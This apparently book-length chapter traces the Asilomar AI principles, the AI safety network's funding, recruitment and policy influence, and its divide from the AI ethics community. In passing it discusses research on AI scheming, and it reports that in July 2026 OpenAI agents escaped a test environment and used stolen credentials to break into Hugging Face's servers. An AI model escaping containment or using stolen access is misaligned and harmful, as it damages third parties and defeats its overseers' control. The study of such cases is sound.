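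The share of participants who accepted all 23 principles was probably well above 9%, because people who dislike one principle about superintelligence are likely to dislike others, and many principles must have had more than the minimum support. If each principle had 97% support and objections were independent, about half of the participants would accept the whole list. On any of these assumptions, the average participant accepted at least 20.7 of the 23. The rule therefore guaranteed wide agreement with most of the list, but no particular level of agreement with all of it.

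A high threshold also encourages vague wording, because more than a tenth of attendees will reject a principle that takes a side on a disputed question, but they may accept a vaguer version. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the institute's founders, defended the vagueness of the principle that research should aim at "beneficial intelligence", telling Gizmodo in 2017 that the organisers hoped people would interpret it in many ways. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, was less content because he had heard a lot of talk about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values were.

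The "Capability Caution" principle advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", since there is no consensus on the matter. Two researchers agreed with it for different reasons. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took it as a reason to prepare for the worst case, as cryptographers do. Dan Weld, of the University of Washington, agreed with the literal wording because he thought scientists should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him that the principle seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an imminent danger, which he considered a distraction from nearer problems. He was much more worried about job loss, and about terrorists who might program an AI system to kill, than about a system that decided to kill by itself.

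Weld and Yampolskiy both signed, although they differed about which risks should come first. In a survey that measured only support for a sentence, they would count as agreeing. In the terms used for epistemic communities, they endorsed the same text but did not share the causal beliefs behind it.

Later meetings at the same site handled the problem in other ways. The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary conference on biotechnology in 2025 published any document that at least 10% of the roughly 300 attendees endorsed. Cobb, who took part, counts 27 of them, some of which set out both sides of a dispute. This preserved minority opinions but did not show what the conference as a whole wanted. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published a new set of principles under the old name. More than 100 experts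 had deliberated, but the conference secretariat adopted the text on its own authority.

### What the principles changed

Gizmodo reported nearly 2,300 endorsements of the 2017 principles soon after the conference, including 880 from researchers in AI and robotics. It also noted that there was no means of enforcing or updating the principles, and that a developer could violate them without consequences. The Future of Life Institute calls them one of the most influential sets of governance principles, but endorsing them requires nothing further of the signatory, and the institute's account of the conference does not identify a developer that changed a project because of them.

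Lin argued that norms can influence behaviour without legal penalties. His example was the United States, which had not joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but still largely complied with it to avoid condemnation. That example is weaker now, because in 2024 the US government approved the supply of such mines to Ukraine. A norm may also need to be more specific than most of the Asilomar principles for others to notice when someone breaks it. It is much easier to check whether a laboratory has an air lock than whether a company's research aims at beneficial intelligence.

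The principles also had no equivalent of the NIH, which in 1975 funded much of the research on recombinant DNA, had already agreed to write guidelines and could withhold money from laboratories that ignored them. By 2017 private companies were doing much of the leading work in AI with their own money. Aguirre acknowledged this difficulty when he discussed the principle on openness, and hoped companies would find that the benefits of cooperation outweighed the competitive disadvantage of sharing information.

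The clearest trace of the Asilomar principles in government is *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), in which the California Legislature reproduced all 23 word for word six years after the conference. An analysis for the California State Assembly presents them as a way to encourage AI tools that improve people's lives, and mentions the fears of extinction that leading AI developers had voiced that year. The resolution expresses the legislature's opinion and does not bind developers.

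## The informal network around AI safety and its move into policy

The meetings in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar lasted a few days each. In between, the researchers and funders who feared severe harm from advanced AI kept in touch through web forums, grants and jobs at one another's organisations. They had no membership roll or governing body. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), they still had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at larger AI conferences. Even so, they built a common vocabulary and a broadly similar view of the danger, and from 2017 some of them turned that view into advice for governments.

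### A common diagnosis and rival remedies

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the network to two small institutes. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and in 2005 the institute turned to the dangers. Nick Bostrom founded the other, the Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford. The institutes' members wrote most of the early influential articles, though only a minority of them had a background in technical AI research. Safety researchers still use their terms, such as "alignment", which means making an AI system's goals match human values. Yudkowsky's essays formed the core of LessWrong, a shared blog where readers learned both the subject and a style of argument. They were expected to put numbers on their beliefs and to accept unwelcome conclusions.

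A less pessimistic group gained influence from 2015. Its leading figures were the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky. They thought the technical problems were easier than Yudkowsky believed and that AI would improve gradually, so it made sense to experiment on existing systems and to work with the companies that built them. Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, became the network's main grant-maker and had given $330 million to the field by 2023.

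Members still disagree about what to do. Some regard OpenAI and Anthropic as more careful than their rivals, and others blame them for hastening the danger. They also disagree about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say it helped OpenAI accelerate AI progress. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Such arguments rarely end, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Campos and Schiff contrast this with environmental campaigning, where activists can measure water quality or emissions.

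The network fits Haas's definition of an epistemic community only partly. Its members share values and many beliefs about causes, but some want to pause AI development while others want to help the leading companies develop it more safely.

### Four ways of recruiting and persuading

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University, is the fullest study of how this network sustains itself. In an interview with Hendrix (2024) for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed traced the study to 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the field large sums and she wanted to see what a tight-knit and well-placed community would do with the money. The team used the concept of an epistemic culture, meaning the practices by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe.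 The study is qualitative and descriptive, with no survey or measure of influence. In the abstract for a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), the team lists four sites of this culture: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

Forums and career advice bring people into AI safety. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student ends up working at a company that builds language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers from the forums. This is close to what Lave and Wenger meant by moving from the edge of a community to full participation. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have gained "significant trust" from existing members, according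 to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. People can earn this trust by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong, but the moderators say that a job in the field is not enough.

Forecasters estimate when the danger will arrive or how likely it is. Their estimates can change how people spend their time. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone expecting human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. Forecasts are also easy for outsiders to pick up. Hendrix recounts that Senator Chuck Schumer, at one of his forums on AI, asked participants in turn for their "p(doom)", the community's shorthand for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

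Research papers bring concerns about AI safety to scientists who would never read LessWrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Christiano and others, presented controlling AI as a set of practical problems in machine learning. Campos and Schiff credit such work with bringing the subject into mainstream academia.

Prize competitions pay newcomers to engage with the ideas. In 2022 one contest offered $20,000 for short arguments that would convince people that AI safety is important, and another asked students to explain technical research in simpler terms. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, by contrast, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of the danger. The fund closed after his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that November.

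The study is convincing about how ideas circulate, but it did not examine other communities in depth. Many sciences also have student societies, mentors and prizes, so it cannot show that AI safety depends on them more than other fields do. Ahmed makes a sharper point about disclosure in the interview with Hendrix. Some computer science professors took Future Fund money to free themselves from teaching without looking into the ideas behind it, and Ahmed's team saw forum members advise each other to play down links with effective altruism. Newcomers who do not know where a grant or an argument comes from have less chance to question it.

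### People and money

The network was small when it first approached governments, and it remains small beside the industry it studies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the network had the equivalent of 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff grew from 300 to 600 over that period, and staff in policy, governance and advocacy grew from 100 to 500.

These figures are rough, intuitive guesses that the analyst made for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One reader noticed that every revision had also raised the numbers for past years, which suggested that the latest count might be too low by 50 to 100%. The fivefold rise in policy staff also comes partly from including more organisations in 2025. A separate calculation in the analysis gives annual growth of 21% for technical staff and about 30% for the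 rest, but it assumes that each organisation has always been its present size, so it misses growth within organisations. Policy work has probably grown by more than 30% a year but less than the 71% implied by the headline figures.

Training programmes supply many of the network's recruits. The best known, MATS, pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Transformer reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

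Funding for AI safety is more concentrated than the people working on it. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, still gives far more than any other funder. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) warns that its figures are often best guesses and that some grants may appear twice, but the differences between funders are too large for these errors to explain.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
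|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

By these figures from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving gave nearly seven times as much as Longview in 2025 and expected to give about three times as much in 2026. Another established donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, including about $29 million (86%) for AI projects, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Coefficient Giving has begun to rely less on Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied most of its money. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from other donors that year, across all its causes.

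The next large donors to AI safety may be people who have grown rich from AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) made this point before Anthropic's shares began trading in November. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Charities for global health and animal welfare hope for a share. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027. But if 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, it would exceed everything Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety in 2026. Organisations that evaluate or criticise Anthropic could then depend on donors whose wealth rises and falls with its share price.

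### The researchers who connect the institutions

Funding explains how organisations survive, but not how they learn from one another. *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), a study by social science doctoral students at Columbia University, examines this learning through co-authorship. It covers 200 AI safety papers published between 2015 and 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and links any two people who wrote a paper together.

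A paper with dozens of authors would create hundreds of links and dominate the network, so the students made each link weaker as the number of authors grew. For a paper with *n* authors, the link between any two of them has a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1). Two people who write a paper together get a link of 1, while any two members of a ten-person team get a link of one third. The students then calculated each author's *betweenness centrality*, which measures how often the shortest path between two other people in the network passes through that author. A high score suggests that the author is a broker, in the terms used for communities of practice.

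More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network, although academics and company researchers formed distinct clusters within it. Researchers who listed different affiliations on different papers made up less than 10% of the authors, but over 60% of those in the top quarter for betweenness. Most of these researchers had changed jobs mid-career, often between a university and a company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but universities were the most central institutions because company researchers collaborated less with outsiders. The students compare the field to a trading zone, where institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while keeping their independence.

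The method may explain part of the result about brokers. Authors can list several affiliations across the collection only if they have several papers in it, and people with more papers also tend to have more co-authors and higher betweenness. Comparing authors with equal numbers of papers would show how much changing employers matters in itself.

The choice of papers is another difficulty, because a collection built from one community's canon is likely to look well connected. The students began with landmark papers and checked their list against LessWrong's selection of its best posts, two university reading lists and the references in a textbook. Readers pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that adding the output of similar programmes might bring the total to between 400 and 500. Fellows in these programmes may also list the university where they are studying,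 which would make universities look more central than they are. The students plan to test a larger collection. For now, the study supports only the conclusion that, among the papers the community values most, a small number of mobile researchers link institutions that would otherwise have less contact. It does not cover links to the AI ethics community, which other research has found to be widely separated from the AI safety community.

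### From technical research to policy advice

In February 2017, a month after the Asilomar conference, researchers held a two-day workshop in Oxford on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. The workshop led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which had 26 authors from universities, civil society groups and OpenAI. Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk led the work. Belfield, whose analysis of activism by the AI community appears earlier, was a co-author.

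The report covered only about the next five years and set aside superintelligence. It sorted threats by the kind of security they endangered: digital, as when software automates hacking; physical, as when someone turns a drone into a weapon; and political, as when a state uses AI for surveillance or tailored propaganda. It urged policymakers to work closely with technical researchers and asked researchers to consider misuse before publishing. It also recommended practices from computer security, such as hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. This new framing connected AI risk to the work of officials who already dealt with hacking, terrorism and propaganda but had no reason to think about superintelligence.

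In February 2019 OpenAI acted on a similar concern when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. It released the model in stages over the following months. Brundage had by then joined OpenAI, and Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the report, was its policy director. With both of them there, the report's ideas probably reached the company, although it could have made the same decision without the workshop.

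Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at the Future of Humanity Institute, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in August 2018. He divided the subject into three areas of research: the technical landscape (what AI can do and how fast it is improving), AI politics (how companies and states compete and cooperate over it), and ideal governance (what institutions people should want if they could agree). The agenda's list of open questions showed students of law, economics and international relations how they could contribute to a field where mathematicians and programmers had been most in demand. Dafoe's group became the Centre for the Governance of AI, and several of its members later advised companies and governments.

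Belfield found in 2020 that the AI community had contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. It had also helped write the European Union's ethics guidelines, and Commissioner Margrethe Vestager had strongly indicated that future EU regulation would build on that work. But Belfield's "AI community" was much broader than the safety network.

The network moved into policy faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Open Philanthropy quickly increased its grants for policy work, according to Campos and Schiff, and politicians wanted advice from a field with few experts. Fellowships were one way to meet this demand. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies and pays many of them. A legislator's office gains an expert at little or no cost, and the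 fellow learns how officials write laws and often stays in government.

When governments began setting up bodies to test advanced AI in 2023, they also recruited from the network. Britain hired Jade Leung, who had worked with Dafoe in Oxford before moving to OpenAI. Christiano became head of safety at the US government's AI institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### What the appointments prove

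Salaries, grants and job titles are on record, but the effect of these people on decisions is harder to establish, and commentators often infer it from their presence. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, but he gave no source for the figure. Even an exact figure would show only how much access the money had bought. Evidence of influence would be a clause that a fellow drafted and the legislator kept, or an official who changed position after hearing a fellow's advice.

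Christiano's appointment to the US AI Safety Institute suggests that the network could influence how the institute tested models, since model testing was part of his job. The appointment cannot explain why the institute exists, because the government had created it before hiring him.

Similar language is also weak evidence of influence. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, cites a US Senate working group's AI policy plan, which has a section on safeguarding against AI risks, as a sign of the community's influence. But the word "safety" doesn't show where an idea came from, as Wang (2024) explains in *Contesting AI Safety*. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used it to mean preventing unintended harm, including discrimination. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used it to mean preventing mass casualties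 and great financial damage. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included both meanings. Wang calls safety a *boundary object*, an idea loose enough for different communities of practice to cooperate on without agreeing on a definition. The senators may have taken their concern from the safety network, civil rights groups or both.

SB 1047 is a better-documented case because it was co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a central organisation in the network. The group's aims were clear, and it clearly helped to write the bill, but the bill failed. Frazier likewise points out that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development won headlines without slowing the companies down. The evidence up to 2024 suggests that the network was good at getting its concerns onto the agenda and into government offices, but much less able to secure a decision that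 required sacrifice.

### The charge of insularity

The practices that hold the network together may also make its mistakes harder to correct. Campos and Schiff cite critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture". These critics compare its closeness to industry with a world in which environmental activists and oil executives were good friends, and they suspect that these ties discourage funders from supporting work that AI companies would find hostile.

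Transformer makes the fullest version of the case. Researchers, funders and company staff in London and the San Francisco Bay Area share offices, homes and friends. The evaluation organisation METR, for example, grew out of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has also hired people from Coefficient Giving. A few ideas can dominate such a setting without facing much criticism. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own primary funder. This gives it a reason to be gentle with the network, so its criticism is somewhat more credible, but its reassurance that people mostly handle these conflicts of interest in good faith deserves more caution.

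One example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributed that enthusiasm to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers reinvented existing methods because they did not engage with mainstream conferences. Hendrycks belongs to the network, so this was also a case of its members criticising each other in public.

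A more serious accusation concerns research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. The ape researchers were fond of their animals and hoped to succeed. They relied on striking anecdotes, read human meanings into the apes' signs and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. Herbert Terrace reviewed films of the chimpanzee Nim and found that many of its signs followed prompts from its teachers. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in papers on scheming. Most of these papers came from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expected dangerous AI soon and might therefore over-interpret odd behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues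 did not dismiss the risk, but wanted stronger evidence for it.

Later events have answered only part of this criticism. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers no longer need a contrived experiment to show that AI systems can do such things. But the agents were looking for information they needed for a task, and the break-in alone does not show that they had hidden aims. To test for such aims, researchers still need the controls and clear definitions that Summerfield and colleagues recommended.

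Defenders of the network have several replies. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also in poor condition, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. And the community was small because few others wanted to join. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until recently most academics thought the field "very fringe", but Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, says safety is now a "super, super hot topic" among students.

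The network became close-knit because it had few members, and academic interest may gradually open it up. Speed is a weaker defence of the network's informality, because a false result does more harm when it spreads quickly. Krueger has also collected the reasons that researchers outside universities give for avoiding academic publication. Some say they are too busy or do not know how to write such papers. Others say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, which is much the same thing that critics complain about.

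Frazier denies that the group is exclusive, pointing to members in many countries and professions. But he counts everyone who shares a concern about AI as a member, which includes far more people than those who exchange drafts, jobs and grants. Some insiders recognise the danger of groupthink. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people in the field what big mistakes the community had made, and told them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others.

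### Proposed rules for research quality

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code of eight principles for documenting and checking claims about safety. Ordinary AI research mostly shows what a system can do on average, but safety researchers often need to show that a system will not do something even under pressure. Navaie argues that this requires stronger evidence, including tests by independent teams.

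A small pilot study supports part of the diagnosis. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could still be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations seriously, which does not fit the view that the community is blind to its own weaknesses. Navaie coded the papers alone and did not apply the same test to other AI research, so the pilot cannot show that safety papers are worse than other AI papers in this respect.

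The code would be voluntary, and a laboratory that adopted it alone would have to do more work than its competitors. Navaie therefore wants conferences, funders and laboratories to apply it. One funder provides so much of the field's money that it could probably make independent checks normal by requiring them in its grants.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Independent checks also require information, much of which belongs to companies. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a 2025 paper written with colleagues from rival companies and from METR, all three had urged developers to preserve their ability to monitor the reasoning of AI models.

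The two sides gave different accounts, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

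Korbak replied that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had told him more precisely what he had done wrong. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers feared that the handling of the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

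Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing assigned safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. Outsiders cannot judge without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions allowed. Former employees had described OpenAI's caution before, including one who told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications, and that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

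The AI safety network grew through informal exchange between people who knew and trusted each other. Even an outside evaluator with a contract depends on employees to explain what the documents mean, and those employees may have to guess how much they can say. Navaie's code includes a four-level disclosure scale, meant to reconcile openness with the need to protect commercial secrets and information that would be dangerous to publish. If OpenAI and METR had agreed on such a scale beforehand, Korbak would have known what he could tell the evaluators, and the company would have had to name the rule he broke.

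## AI ethics and AI safety: two expert communities that stayed apart

While the AI safety network was growing through forums, grants and shared offices, other researchers were studying software that helped decide who got a job, a loan or a visit from the police. The *AI ethics community* consists of researchers and advocates concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and present harm from AI. Like safety researchers, its members doubted that companies would restrain themselves, and many wanted government rules. Despite this common ground, the two groups built separate conferences, co-wrote mostly within their own group and, in 2023, quarrelled in public about which dangers mattered.

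### From a workshop to FAccT

In early 2014 President Barack Obama ordered a 90-day review of big data. The resulting report warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it, and called for more technical expertise to prevent this. That December, researchers held a one-day workshop in Montreal, at the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The NeurIPS announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, presents the workshop as a response to the report. The organisers wanted to know how a program could classify people accurately without discriminatory bias, which formal definitions of fairness made sense, and how to test whether existing systems complied with a policy.

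The mathematician Cathy O'Neil described the day in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). When she left a job in 2011 to study these questions, she knew of nobody else working on them. By 2014, people from law, computer science and policy were exchanging ideas. The ethics community began with a government request, whereas the safety network had existed for more than a decade before it turned to policy.

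Similar workshops followed on recommender systems and language processing, and in February 2018 they led to a conference called FAT*. The asterisk was a wildcard, as in a computer search, to show that the subject was now wider than machine learning. The organisers expected more than 450 people and selected 17 papers (FAT*, 2018). One of the two prizes went to a calculation of how much accuracy a classifier must lose to become fairer, and the other to a case study of a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Google and Facebook Research were among the funders. The conference affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery in 2019, and the organisers renamed it FAccT after the 2020 meeting. It received 985 papers this year and accepted 325 (FAccT, 2026).

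FAccT reviewers judge papers without knowing who wrote them, so newcomers do not need the trust of existing members, as they do on the AI Alignment Forum. This makes FAccT formally more open, though its participants' views are not necessarily more varied. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports on a questionnaire emailed to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers. Only 60 replied, but of the 54 who described their politics, two-thirds were liberal and none was conservative or libertarian. Respondents also complained about the conference's ties to industry.

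FAccT members seem to agree more on values than on plans. For *Taking Stock at FAccT*, Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) had members write statements about the conference and vote on them online. The 128 participants strongly agreed that FAccT should be open and welcoming, and most thought it was building a community with shared values. They were divided over how much corporate money or presence was acceptable, and over whether FAccT should help to organise alternatives such as mutual aid. FAccT looks like a community of practice with only part of the common policy aim Haas required of an epistemic community.

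### Harm, evidence and remedy

The two communities use many of the same words, including "alignment" and "transparency", but usually study different problems with them.

| | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Discrimination, surveillance, exploitation of workers; already happening, and worst for people with little power | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control; mostly in the future, and potentially for everyone |
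| Usual explanation | Data and institutions carry old inequalities into new systems | Developers specify a goal badly, or a system learns a different one |
| Evidence | Audits of systems in use, case studies, the experience of those affected | Attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, tests of dangerous abilities, theory about future systems |
| Remedy | Regulation, accountable institutions, a say for affected people | Training methods, human oversight, tools for inspecting a model's internal workings |

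An ethics researcher and a safety researcher could examine the same AI system and each miss faults that the other would find. If a company used a language model to screen job applications, the ethics researcher might compare how often it rejects equally qualified men and women, and check whether a rejected applicant can appeal. The safety researcher might hide an instruction in an application to see whether the model obeys it, or check whether the model behaves differently when it appears to be under test.

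### Measuring the divide

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together.

1. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences: four on AI and machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics or safety, including FAccT.
2. They kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias".
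3. A language model discarded papers whose main subject was something else, which left 6,442 papers.
4. Each paper received a score, equal to its safety keywords divided by all its safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 meant pure safety and 0 meant pure ethics. By this measure 2,874 papers were pure safety, 2,959 were pure ethics and only 609 (9.5%) were mixed.
5. Authors received scores in the same way from all their papers. Roytburg and Miller then linked any two people who had written together, leaving out those with a single paper. The final network had 4,564 authors.

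Their main measure is *homophily*, the share of links that join people of the same kind. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla study safety, while Dev, Elif and Farid study ethics. The three safety researchers have all written papers with one another, which makes three links. Elif has written with Dev and Farid, which makes two more, and Carla has written with Dev, which makes six. Five of the six links are within one community, so homophily is 5/6, or 83%. It is lower for each community alone, because the link between Carla and Dev is included in both communities' totals. Three of the four links involving a safety researcher are internal (75%), as are two of the three involving an ethics researcher (67%).

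The real network has almost the same proportions. Overall homophily was 83.1%, with 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. For two communities of similar size, it would be about 50% if people chose co-authors without regard to subject.

However, part of this gap comes from the method. When two researchers write a paper together, its score counts towards both of their labels and makes them more alike. A researcher whose papers all score 1 cannot have written with someone whose papers all score 0, because their joint paper would have a single score. Links between the communities can therefore appear only if the calculation assigns some authors with mixed records to one side or the other, and such authors made up 51% of the network. The 83.1% must therefore also describe authors with mixed records, although Roytburg and Miller suggest that it describes only researchers who work exclusively on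 one subject. Their comparison with randomly shuffled labels cannot remove the problem, because shuffling destroys the resemblance that joint papers create.

### How fragile are the bridges?

If Carla left the six-person network, homophily would rise to 100% and nobody in one community could reach the other. Roytburg and Miller tried this on a larger scale by removing the authors with the most links. Homophily rose to 85.8% without the top 100 authors, 89.7% without the top 200 and 90.7% without the top 400.

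Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of these paths, and the top 5% on 88.1%. (The study's abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are for authors.) They conclude that contact between the two communities depends on a few brokers and is extremely fragile.

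Their own comparisons weaken this conclusion. With shuffled labels, the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the paths, so nearly all of the concentration arises because prolific authors connect everyone to everyone. Removing 100 authors did reduce the top 1%'s share to zero, but those 100 included the entire top 1%, about 46 people.

The distance between the two communities is also modest. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. Ethics researchers were slightly less connected to one another, at 15.0% of pairs, than to safety researchers, probably because ethics is spread across many disciplines.

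The choice of material adds further uncertainty. In a trial on 225 papers, the safety keywords wrongly flagged 41% of unrelated papers and the ethics keywords 56%. The language model removed most of these errors, but the keywords still determined the labels. For example, "AI governance" counted as an ethics term, although many safety researchers work on it. The study also left out preprints, which probably reduces its coverage of safety research more than ethics research, since much of the safety community prefers quick, informal publication. Co-authorship is a narrow measure of contact, because people can read each other's work, argue on a panel or advise the same legislator without writing a paper together.

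The study establishes that most papers use the vocabulary of only one community and that researchers co-author mainly within their own community. It gives much less support to the idea that the communities would be cut off from each other if a few researchers left.

### The distraction argument and the pause letter

The separation also has intellectual causes. The ethics side's main complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, is that concern about a predicted catastrophe diverts limited money, talent and political attention from people AI systems already harm, mostly those with the least power to object. Because such predictions set no date by which they can be proved wrong, they can draw resources away indefinitely. On this view, companies may even benefit, because warnings about superhuman machines advertise their products and distract regulators from what those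 products do now.

The clearest example dates from March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper about the harms of large language models. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that it ignored the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They attributed its priorities to longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority, and called this a dangerous ideology. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" misplaced responsibility, because "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with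 their builders."

They agreed with several of the letter's proposals. Their own paper had recommended ways to tell real from synthetic media, and they too thought unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI. But they wanted the law to make companies document and disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted a voice for the people most affected, including immigrants under digital surveillance at borders, workers traumatised by filtering AI output, and artists whose work companies had taken.

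The co-author Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She also thought the letter's narrative benefited the institute's supporters, who included the Musk Foundation, a major donor.

Roytburg and Miller count broad support for the pause as a sign of common ground between the communities, but this statement is evidence against that reading. It also shows why overlapping remedies did not produce a joint position. Gebru and her colleagues had good reason to refuse to sign, even where they agreed with particular measures, because signing would have helped present AI to governments as a future catastrophe, and officials who accept that framing will look first for remedies to catastrophe.

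Safety researchers can answer the distraction argument in two ways. First, total attention to AI can grow. The number of papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, and over the whole period pure ethics papers slightly outnumbered pure safety ones. Safety research clearly did not crowd out ethics research, though ethics research might have grown faster without it, and paper counts are a poor guide to how legislators spend their time. Second, some of the feared behaviour has now happened. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it became harder to treat research on controlling AI systems as a distraction from real events. The distraction argument remains strong against speculation that nobody can test, and against companies that discuss distant risks to avoid present rules.

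### The scoping argument

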